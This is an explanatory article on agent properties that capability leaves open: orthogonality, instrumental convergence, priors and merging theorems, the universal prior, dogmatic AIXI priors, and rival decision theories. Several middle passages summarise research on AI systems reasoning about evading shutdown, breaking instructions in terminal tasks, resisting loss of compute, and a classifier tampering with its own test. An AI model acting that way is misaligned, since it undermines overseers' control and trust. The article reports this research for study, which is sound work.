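# Agent properties that greater capability alone does not determine

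## What it means for capability to leave a property open

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a chess program, or a language model carrying out tasks on a computer. An agent's capability is how well it predicts, plans and completes assigned tasks across many domains. Agents also differ in ways that capability doesn't obviously measure. Two equally skilled investors may have started with different views of how often markets crash, and they may value free time differently. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which of these differences would fade as agents became more capable.

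Standard definitions of intelligence leave some room for such differences. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the informal version of a well-known definition by Shane Legg and Hutter, in which intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition does not restrict what the goals are.

### The parts of an agent

A common idealisation divides an agent into a prior, a set of final goals and a decision theory. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before considering its evidence. Final goals are the things it values for their own sake, and their weights determine how much of one it would give up for another. The decision theory is the rule the agent uses to choose, given its beliefs and values.

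Suppose the agent has prior P and evidence E, and scores each outcome o as U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + …, where each u measures success at one final goal and each w is that goal's weight. It then picks the act a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(o if a, given E) × U(o),

summing over the possible outcomes. The small word "if" stands in for the decision theory. To work out the sum, the agent must suppose that it performs the act and ask what would follow, and there is more than one way to do the supposing. As MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out, theorists who agree on an agent's beliefs and on its objective still dispute the right procedure for choosing.

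An agent with better inference gets closer to the conclusions that P and E jointly support. Better search finds acts that a weaker agent would never have considered, and better planning predicts an act's results further ahead. All of these operations take the prior, the weights and the reading of "if" as inputs. For example, if the sign of a chess program's scoring function is flipped, the same search code will find ways to lose just as effectively.

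The idealisation may fit real systems badly. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that many arguments about artificial agents assume that these agents have goals and optimise them, an assumption that may not be obvious. Nobody can tell how much weight a language model gives each final goal by inspecting its internals, so researchers infer this from its behaviour.

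### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The best-known claim that capability leaves a property open is the orthogonality thesis, which concerns final goals, or what an agent ultimately wants. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go together with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. On this view, an extremely intelligent machine could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on one beach.

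The hedge "more or less" covers a few odd cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also deliberately writes of intelligence rather than rationality, and explains the choice with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Many people would call him irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and the thesis requires only skill at planning. Objectors reply that intelligence and values are not so independent. One objection, which *Superintelligence 9*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's later book, takes from John Danaher, is that some true beliefs motivate whoever holds them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects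 instead that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

Bostrom's thesis covers only final goals. An argument that goals can vary freely does not by itself establish that priors or decision theories can too, so each of those needs a separate argument.

Bostrom paired the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for so wide a range of final goals that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact and acquiring resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to make paperclips could both use more computers. The two theses are compatible, and if both are right, many capable agents will pursue similar intermediate goals even when their final goals differ.

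It is less clear how much the convergence claim predicts. Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's sentence. Goal Realization holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The first claim supports the second less than it seems to, because agents usually have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. Tarsney (2025), who formalises the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is less critical and finds some truth in it, but concludes that without knowing an agent's final goals, one often cannot even rank its options by how much power they bring. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

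### Possible, stable, or produced by training

Thorstad's split suggests a wider one. When somebody says that capability leaves a property open, they may have any of these claims in mind:

- Possibility: a highly capable agent could have the property.
- Stability: a capable agent that had the property, and could change it, would choose on reflection to keep it.
- Production: the process that makes agents capable tends to give them the property.

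An excellent lawyer can have the habit of answering work email at the dinner table. She would drop it at once if offered a painless way to do so, yet ten years at a firm that rewards quick replies reliably produces it. She can also be a vegetarian, and would remain one on reflection, but nothing in her legal training tended to make her one.

Possibility is the easiest of these to establish, because one coherent example is enough. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues this way for a narrower version of orthogonality. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run, then moves to agents that could physically exist, giving each essentially arbitrary goals. Such an argument establishes little about what anyone will build because, as Bostrom notes in a footnote, a combination may be logically possible but not easy to create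 in practice. *Superintelligence 9* raises the research question of whether to expect some correlation between intelligence and final goals in AI systems built from scratch, even if every pairing is possible in principle.

Evidence about stability comes mostly from arguments about what an agent would choose by its own present standards. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip-making machine that considers switching its final goal to thumbtacks. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result, so it will normally keep its current goal. But among rivals who can partly observe its goals, the machine might produce more paperclips if it came to value keeping its promises. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, on which a given goal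 and level of intelligence are compatible in any environment, from a weak one, on which they are compatible in at least one environment. Their examples count against the strong thesis but not the weak one. The same test may give a different result for decision theories, since some theorists hold that certain agents would rewrite their own decision rule.

Whether a particular way of making agents produces a given property is an empirical question. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 snapshots of one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from the later part of its training. The prompts come from a benchmark designed to detect reasoning about things like evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, 25.0% of its responses counted as instrumental in this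 sense. Training on preferences between answers raised this to 38.2%. The model was then trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which developers use to improve reasoning. During this stage the rate rose to 46.1% near step 200 and ended at 11.8%.

Instrumental behaviour had risen by step 200 of the training for reasoning but ended below where it started, so a study's conclusion would depend on which snapshots it compared. The height of the peak is doubtful because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses there. The overall fall is better supported. Between the first and last snapshots, 13 prompts stopped drawing an instrumental response and 3 started to, and the judges agreed on 88% of responses at the last snapshot. A larger model in the same family also ended lower than it began. These results cover only one family and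 one benchmark, and they concern what a model writes when prompted, which may not reflect any goal it has.

Comparisons between finished models are the other source of evidence. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran ten models 1,680 times in total on computer terminal tasks where breaking an instruction would have been useful. Violations were rare, and two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of them. Breaking instructions therefore looks more like a peculiarity of certain models than something that comes with capability in general, but three of the tasks produced 84.9% of the violations, so the choice of tasks may also have affected the results.

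It is also hard to tell whether a behaviour that looks instrumental serves a further goal. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports a test in which models learned that a game would have no further rounds. If a model avoids losing computing power only because it will need it later, this aversion should then fade. GPT-4o's aversion to losing processors did weaken, but the model became more sensitive to oversight, which the instrumental account does not predict. GPT-5's aversion to restrictions on its capabilities lost statistical significance, but this is weak support for the instrumental account because the coefficient moved only from −0.20 to −0.16.

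### Convergent rationality

Some researchers expect capability to leave much less open, because they think capable systems drift towards one ideal form of reasoning wherever they start. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger named this expectation in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019). In the discussion under the post, he preferred to say that unbounded increases in a system's capabilities drive an unbounded increase in how rational, or agent-like, it is. Rationality here roughly means consequentialism, or doing whatever best promotes one's goals.

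Krueger's test case is a program that learns to classify examples and is scored on accuracy. In most such problems, better prediction alone can't reach 100% because the data are noisy. A program that could tamper with the test so that every example belonged to a single class would score perfectly, and a consequentialist that valued accuracy would do this. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't tamper with the test even when they can. If a strong version of the thesis is right, they would start to do so with enough capacity and optimisation pressure.

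Krueger suspects that this is wrong. He compares self-improvement to repeatedly adding one to a finite number, which never reaches ω, the first infinite ordinal. An imperfectly rational agent may likewise be unable to improve itself past some limit. Rationality also looks to him like a design choice, since engineers can make a system short-sighted or restrict the hypotheses it can consider, and the system may still be very capable.

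However, he takes the idea of inner optimisers seriously. For a complicated enough task, the simplest solution that training can find may be a process inside the system that pursues its own goals. A simulated robot trained by OpenAI offers a small precedent for training getting round a designer's restriction. Its controller had no memory, but the researchers came to believe that the robot sometimes stored information in the position of its arms.

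The comparison with ordinals is about stability, or what an agent would make of itself by its own standards, while inner optimisers are about what kinds of agent get produced. Krueger allows that the answers may differ, since random variation and evolution-like pressures could carry AI systems across boundaries that deliberate self-improvement would never cross. He also concedes that the thesis has several versions that nobody had yet distinguished, and that it is not yet specific enough to accept or reject.

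Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied under Krueger's post that advanced systems will probably pursue goals competently because people want things done, and goal-directed systems are the kind they know how to build. People could also build capable systems that aren't goal-directed, and Shah gives Google Maps as an example. Krueger agrees that these incentives matter and considers them the larger source of risk, but he treats them as separate from the thesis. That seems right, because if agents are alike only because their makers all wanted the same thing, the similarity doesn't come from their capability.

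Agents also don't always have a strong incentive to become coherent. If an agent's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom observes that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that never bets, has little reason to spend effort making its beliefs consistent.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

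Convergence on ideal reasoning also requires an ideal to converge on. In at least one family of problems, theorists still disagree about what that ideal is after decades of work. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor, who has been right 99% of the time, put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that you would one-box. The contents are now fixed.

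| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Its choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. If q is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so the agent takes both boxes.

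An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected value, treating the act itself as evidence about the state of the world. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, and its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box. With these payoffs, it would make the same choice for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

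In MacDermott and colleagues' notation, EDT computes the expectation of U given D = d, where D is the decision, and CDT computes it given do(D = d). The "do" marks an intervention in which the agent imagines setting its act from outside, which cuts the link between the act and its causes, including the traits the predictor studied.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newest of the three. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. It compares the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work they must give the same answer to the same sum. An FDT agent therefore never considers the case in which it takes both boxes after a well-functioning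 predictor foresaw it taking one, so it takes one box. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), an FDT agent considers which output of its decision function would be best, whereas agents following the older theories consider which physical action would be best.

FDT and EDT recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem but different choices in the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An agent who enjoys smoking must decide whether to smoke. An EDT agent, at least on the simplest version of the theory, abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because abstaining would not prevent the cancer. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, contains no model of the agent's decision.

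In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents who reason identically must each choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent that follows causal decision theory defects because its choice has no causal effect on its twin, while agents that follow evidential or functional decision theory cooperate. People seldom meet exact copies of themselves, but MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to do so often, since others can duplicate or inspect a program's code.

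Greater skill at prediction would not obviously settle the debate over Newcomb's problem. Both sides already agree that one-boxers tend to leave with $1 million and two-boxers with $1,000. Defenders of one-boxing take this as proof that it is the right choice. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that anyone who got the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a way of reconciling the two sides, in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, even though one-boxing itself remains irrational.

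## Formal results: when evidence removes differences in priors and when it does not

Two agents with the same goals and decision theory may still choose differently if they started from different priors. Capable agents gather plenty of evidence and draw the right conclusions from it, which might remove this difference. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, shows when it does. The rule multiplies an agent's odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under that hypothesis than under its rival.

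Suppose Ana gives a hypothesis odds of 1:1 relative to its only rival, while Ben gives it odds of 1:1,000,000. Each observation they share is ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true as it is if the rival is true.

| Observations | Ana's odds | Ana's probability | Ben's odds | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% | 1:1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 1,000:1 | 99.9% | 1:1,000 | 0.1% |
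| 6 | 1,000,000:1 | 99.9999% | 1:1 | 50% |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000:1 | almost 100% | 1,000,000:1 | 99.9999% |

Ana's odds are a million times Ben's in every row, but after 12 observations this hardly matters because both are nearly certain. Their probabilities move further apart before they come together. After three observations, Ana is almost sure the hypothesis is true and Ben is almost sure it is false.

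Now suppose that the two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so Ana stays at 50% and Ben at one in a million, however much they see and however well they reason. For example, the hypotheses might differ only about what would happen if somebody pressed a button that nobody has ever pressed. Ana and Ben would agree about everything they observe, but they could disagree about whether to press the button.

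### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that shared evidence brings a very wide range of opinions together, on one main condition. For Ana to expect agreement, Ben must not have ruled out anything she considers possible. More exactly, every event that has probability zero for Ben must also have probability zero for Ana. Mathematicians call this absolute continuity.

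The theorem measures disagreement by the largest gap between the probabilities that Ana and Ben give to any one event, including events about the whole infinite future. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2018) gives a version in which both see the same growing body of evidence, which eventually settles every question. If the condition holds, Ana assigns probability 1 to the gap shrinking to zero. If each gives positive probability to every event that the other does, both expect to agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* also covers this two-way version.

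The condition is almost necessary. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that if Ben gives some probability to every finite run of data, Ana can expect his forecasts to merge with hers only if the condition holds. The theorem also assumes countable additivity, under which the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice do not require countable additivity. Without it, two agents may give the same probability to every finite run of data and still disagree about the infinite future, in which case no observation favours either of them, as with the button.

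Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens when the condition holds only in part. One can always write Ana's probabilities as a mixture,

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ,

where Pᵃ satisfies the condition relative to Ben, and Pˢ gives probability 1 to something that Ben has ruled out. Ana must then assign probability δ to merging with Ben and 1 − δ to the gap between them growing to its maximum. She can't coherently expect them to settle at some moderate level of disagreement.

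For example, suppose Ben is certain that a coin is fair. Ana thinks it 70% likely to be fair and 30% likely to land heads two-thirds of the time. Both consider every finite run of tosses possible, so no single observation will refute Ben. But he has given probability zero to a long-run frequency of two-thirds, and Ana hasn't, so δ is 0.7. If the coin is biased, Ana will learn this, but Ben will go on expecting heads half the time and remain certain that they will end up agreeing.

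Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. Such a requirement would have to specify the opinions with which everybody's prior must be compatible, and they find no principled way to do that. A rule against giving any possibility zero probability doesn't help, because when there are enough possibilities, as with the exact length of a boxing match, every prior must give zero to some of them. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) is more favorable to merging, and treats agreement between inquirers as arguably the best available proxy for objectivity. But it accepts that the conditions for merging are substantive, since the inquirers must share some basic assumptions about how their data arise.

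Even when the condition holds, the theorem shows only that Ana is certain she and Ben will merge, and her probabilities may be badly wrong about the actual world. The theorem also describes what happens in the limit, and a finite amount of evidence can move reasonable people further apart. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two agents give a claim G probabilities of 10% and 90%, and both regard a coin as fair and unrelated to G. Both therefore give 50% to the statement "either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails". When the coin lands heads, both agents update without making a mistake, and their probabilities for that statement move to 10% and 90%.

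Greater capability would let Ana and Ben collect more data and avoid arithmetic errors, but it wouldn't change what Ben had ruled out before he saw any data.

### The universal prior

Ben's trouble with the coin suggests a remedy, which is to start from a prior that rules out as little as possible. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed one that gives some probability to every pattern a computer could generate. Encode all observations as a string of 0s and 1s, and choose a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. This is the reference machine. The prior probability of a string x is then the chance that U's output would begin with x if its input came from tosses of a fair coin:

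M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

summing over the programs p that make U print something beginning with x, and leaving out any program that merely adds surplus bits to a shorter one that already does so. A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so strings with short programs get most of the probability. The length of the shortest program for x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). (The probabilities can add up to slightly less than 1, because some programs stop printing, but rescaling repairs this.)

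The universal prior is equivalent to a weighted mixture that gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains what this guarantees. Under log loss, a forecaster who gave probability q to what then happened loses log₂(1/q) bits. If a hypothesis has weight w in the mixture, an agent using the mixture has a total lifetime loss at most log₂(1/w) bits greater than that of an agent who believed the hypothesis from the start. For a weight of one in a million, the difference is at most about 20 bits. Solomonoff also proved that if computable probabilities generate the data, the agent's predictions converge to them.

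But there are infinitely many universal machines, and each defines its own prior. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine U can imitate another, V, by first reading a translation program of some fixed length c, so for every string x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, and M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x).

The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x, so neither prior rules out anything that the other allows. But c has no upper limit across pairs of machines. If c is 20 bits, one prior can give a string about a million times the probability that the other gives it, the same factor that separates Ana and Ben. If c is 1,000 bits, the factor can reach about 10³⁰¹, and it would take about 300 tenfold observations to offset it.

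Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. If we fix two machines and then let the string grow, the difference between the string's complexities on the two machines, divided by the string's length, goes to zero. But if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the difference can be arbitrarily large. An agent making a decision is in the second situation because it has only one finite history.

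Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) illustrates the problem with a string of ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, "print zeros forever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros, then ones", so the next bit is probably a zero. A "gruesome" machine might have the second instruction built in as a basic operation, which would make a one the simpler continuation. Defenders answer that all such priors converge with enough data, and Neth accepts that they do.

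However, no computer can calculate the universal prior, and a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam shows why no computable substitute can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, a program can generate an endless sequence by repeatedly calculating the predictor's probability for the next bit and writing down the less likely one. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

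The universal prior has computable approximations, but Neth shows that different approximations don't always converge. Universal convergence is therefore guaranteed only for priors that no agent could use, so no real agent has that guarantee, however capable it is.

### A prior that stops an agent from exploring

The agents discussed so far only observe. An agent that acts also determines what evidence it gets, which makes the choice of prior matter much more. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, the ideal agent that Armstrong used in his argument for orthogonality. AIXI has unlimited computing power. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts from a universal prior over all environments that a computer could simulate or approximate, updates on everything it sees, and chooses the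 actions with the highest expected reward.

Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior for AIXI as follows. Choose any policy π that a computer could follow, such as "always pull the left lever". Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Now define a special environment ν, which behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. Then mix the two, using a small number ε:

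ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal prior, since every environment with positive weight in ξ also has positive weight in ξ′. With ε = 0.01, the agent initially considers ν 100 times as likely as ξ. While it follows π, the two make identical predictions, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 100 to 1.

Suppose the left lever pays 0.1 per round and the right lever, which the agent has never touched, would pay 1. The agent expects about 0.1 per round from staying with the left lever. If it pulls the right one, it expects nothing in the case where ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so the value of pulling it is at most

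(1/1.01) × 0 + (0.01/1.01) × 1 ≈ 0.0099.

It therefore pulls the left lever forever. It would consider switching only if its expected reward from the left lever fell to about 0.01.

The agent is right about everything it sees. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, but AIXI need not learn the value of actions it never takes. Merging doesn't help because the two hypotheses differ only over the right lever. That lever is like the unpressed button, and here the agent's own prior keeps it from being tried.

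The construction also affects Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which averages an agent's success over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value when its score is computed with a different universal prior. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", gets a nearly perfect score under some universal prior. An agent's intelligence under this definition therefore depends on which prior is chosen.

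Ordinary capability tests would detect an agent that pulled the wrong lever all day. But π can be any computable policy, including one that does well on every task in a test and avoids one kind of action that the test never requires. Such an agent would look very capable, and more evidence of the kind it collects would not make it stop avoiding that action.

Another bad prior, the "indifference" prior, makes all policies look equally good to an agent that cares only about its first m steps, because it scrambles the connection between actions and results during those steps. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel" prior that prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from taking any action.

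Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors as unnatural, but excluding such machines requires a criterion for naturalness. Requiring short translation programs to and from a standard machine would not exclude a dogmatic machine built for a simple policy π. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. In the other direction, the length of the translation program depends mainly on the length of the descriptions of the standard machine, π and ε, so a simple policy adds little. The requirement also presupposes a choice of standard machine.

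Some agents avoid this failure. An agent that cares only about its next reward still succeeds at predicting sequences, because the prospect of later punishment doesn't affect its choices. Bayesian agents also do well in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, provided they look further and further ahead as time goes on.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss an algorithm called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum whatever the reference machine. They have reservations about it because it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

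An agent with the dogmatic prior would also refuse this remedy, because it calculates that exploring would almost certainly lead to hell. The prior is therefore reflectively stable, in addition to being possible. Leike and Hutter chose it to cause the failure, however, and the proof gives no reason to expect such a prior in trained systems.

### Arguments for and against a single rational prior

If rationality allowed only one prior, ideally rational agents with the same evidence would never disagree. There are two traditional candidates for such a prior, one based on simplicity and one based on indifference. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents the universal prior as a compromise between them, since it gives every computable hypothesis some probability and gives simpler ones more.

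The case for preferring simpler hypotheses is that some preference is unavoidable, and this one matches how people reason. After seeing many green emeralds, people expect the next one to be green. They don't take seriously the rival hypothesis that emeralds are green if already observed and blue otherwise, although it fits the data equally well. However, without an independent reason to prefer natural machines to machines that favor hypotheses like this one, the formal theory doesn't determine which hypothesis is simpler.

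Attempts to find a reason to prefer one reference machine have not gone well. Markus Müller tried to identify a standard machine by ranking universal machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution this required does not exist. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the physical universe itself as the reference machine. It also reports that Solomonoff once found an objective machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information. Solomonoff considered subjectivity a desirable and necessary feature of the theory.

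Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why universal priors are reliable. One can define the same family of priors without mentioning short programs, and they are reliable because they give positive weight to every hypothesis in a very large class. A prior could give all these hypotheses positive weight and still rank them in almost any order.

Indifference, the rule that equal ignorance calls for equal probabilities, gives different results depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, gives the example of a six-year-old godson who knows only the names of the three candidates in the 2020 US presidential election, Joe, Donald and Jo. He could give each of them one third, or he could split his confidence equally between Joe winning and Joe losing, which gives Joe one half and, if he divides the rest equally, Donald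 and Jo one quarter each. Pettigrew once argued that the boy should spread his confidence equally over the finest division his concepts allow, but now rejects that argument.

Pettigrew defends permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make several different degrees of belief rational. The argument has two premises. The first is that beliefs are rational if it would be rational to choose them, supposing you could choose your beliefs and cared only about their value as beliefs, such as their accuracy. The second is that people may rationally differ in how much risk they take in pursuing that value. William James made a similar point in 1897, when he wrote that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and thought it was up to each person how to balance the two.

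Someone choosing a prior has no probabilities yet, so they can't calculate which choice has the highest expected accuracy. Pettigrew argues for a family of rules that extend the Hurwicz criterion, which judges an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. For a single yes-or-no question, with inaccuracy measured by squared error, a belief of 80% has an inaccuracy of 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. A person who gives the best case half the weight or less should start at 50%. A person who gives it a weight of 0.8 does best at 80%, where the weighted inaccuracy is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 at 50%. But 20% does as well as 80%, so two people who use the same weight may start on opposite sides of the question.

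Opponents are most likely to dispute the premise about risk. If only cautious attitudes were rational, the same reasoning would lead everyone in this example to 50%, the value that indifference gives. Pettigrew admits this weakness, and that slightly stronger versions of some of the position's principles would imply that only one response is rational.

Permissivism is compatible with merging. People who start at 80% and 20% confidence in "yes" will both be above 96% after two observations that each multiply the odds of "yes" by ten. If Pettigrew is right, though, two ideally rational agents can disagree at any given moment, and becoming more rational won't determine which prior either should have started with.

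### Agents that keep acting on their first prior

Even agents with identical beliefs can act differently. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, even after learning more. The usual example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $100. If it lands tails, she gives you $1,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on heads.

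Suppose Ana and Ben are both updateless. Ana's prior probability of tails is 0.5, and Ben's is 0.01. For Ana, the policy of paying on heads is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. For Ben, it is worth 0.01 × $1,000 − 0.99 × $100 = −$89. The coin lands heads, and both see it. They now have the same beliefs about the coin, but Ana hands over $100 and Ben refuses. If both had updated in the ordinary way, neither would have paid, because paying could no longer gain them anything.

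An updateless agent does learn, because in most problems its best policy is to observe first and then act on what it sees. Its prior still matters when its choice in one situation affects what happens in another that might have arisen instead, as happens whenever other agents predict its behaviour. The agent then weighs those situations by its prior probabilities, however much it has learned since.

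Martín Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), argues that this makes updateless agents dangerous to themselves and each other. In the game of Chicken, for example, each player wants the other to back down, and both do very badly if neither does. An agent with hasty early beliefs may think that its opponent will probably give way. Committing to aggression immediately then seems to be its best policy, since further thought might give it a reason to back down. If both agents reason like this, they end up in the conflict that both most wanted to avoid. Soto and others call this a commitment race, and they call a prior that stops an agent from thinking further a trapped prior.

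Soto argues that an agent does not solve this problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, others can exploit the agent just as before, and if it doesn't, the agent is updateless again. In Soto's view, no rule for what to update on works for every prior.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-developed functional decision theory, objected in the comments that updatelessness has nothing to do with fearing information. An updateless agent responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant, except perhaps when a perverse agent punishes it for knowing something. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to coordinate on outcomes that capture every available mutual gain.

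Soto agrees that an updateless agent can plan to use information, but points out that it makes the plan from its prior, so the plan may be bad. Superintelligence doesn't obviously help, because some tasks get harder as the players get smarter. For example, a smarter Go player can beat humans more easily but has no easier time beating a copy of itself. Smarter agents will get better at cooperating, but also at taking slightly more than their share.

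Another commenter proposed a compromise in which agents update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that other agents might still try to gain by committing before thinking things through, especially if they started from very different priors.

Soto and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about which priors real superintelligences will have. Soto concedes that most deliberation is probably safe, and that the problem might almost disappear for the priors of actual machines. A system might also notice, before it gets trapped, that certain kinds of facts are safe to learn. But Soto gives less than even odds that most superintelligences will converge on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate without commitment races. A newly built system would know about as much game theory as its makers do,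 and would have to choose its commitments before it had learned enough to judge them.

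## Formal arguments: whether capable agents settle on one decision theory

Ana and Ben used the same decision rule and differed only in their priors. Agents can also start with different decision rules, but a simple argument suggests that capability would remove this difference. According to this argument, some decision theories get better results than others, and a capable agent can work out which one gets the best results. If it can change how it decides, it will adopt that theory, whichever one it started with.

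The argument that capable agents settle on one decision theory works only if agents with different theories would all accept the same ranking of theories, and if each agent has a reason, by its own present standards, to switch. Human specialists have not converged on one theory. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts 57 years of debate over Newcomb's problem without a consensus.

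### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem much richer than two-boxers. Evidential decision theorists therefore ask causal decision theorists, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom *Newcomb University* quotes, holds that one-boxing is certain to enrich us. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality did not produce the best results, because people could then do worse by adopting it.

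Causal theorists reply that this compares people whose boxes had different contents, and that among people whose boxes had the same contents, two-boxers always get $1,000 more. Both comparisons are correct, but the first lets the prediction vary with the choice and the second holds it fixed. The two sides disagree about which a rational agent should do.

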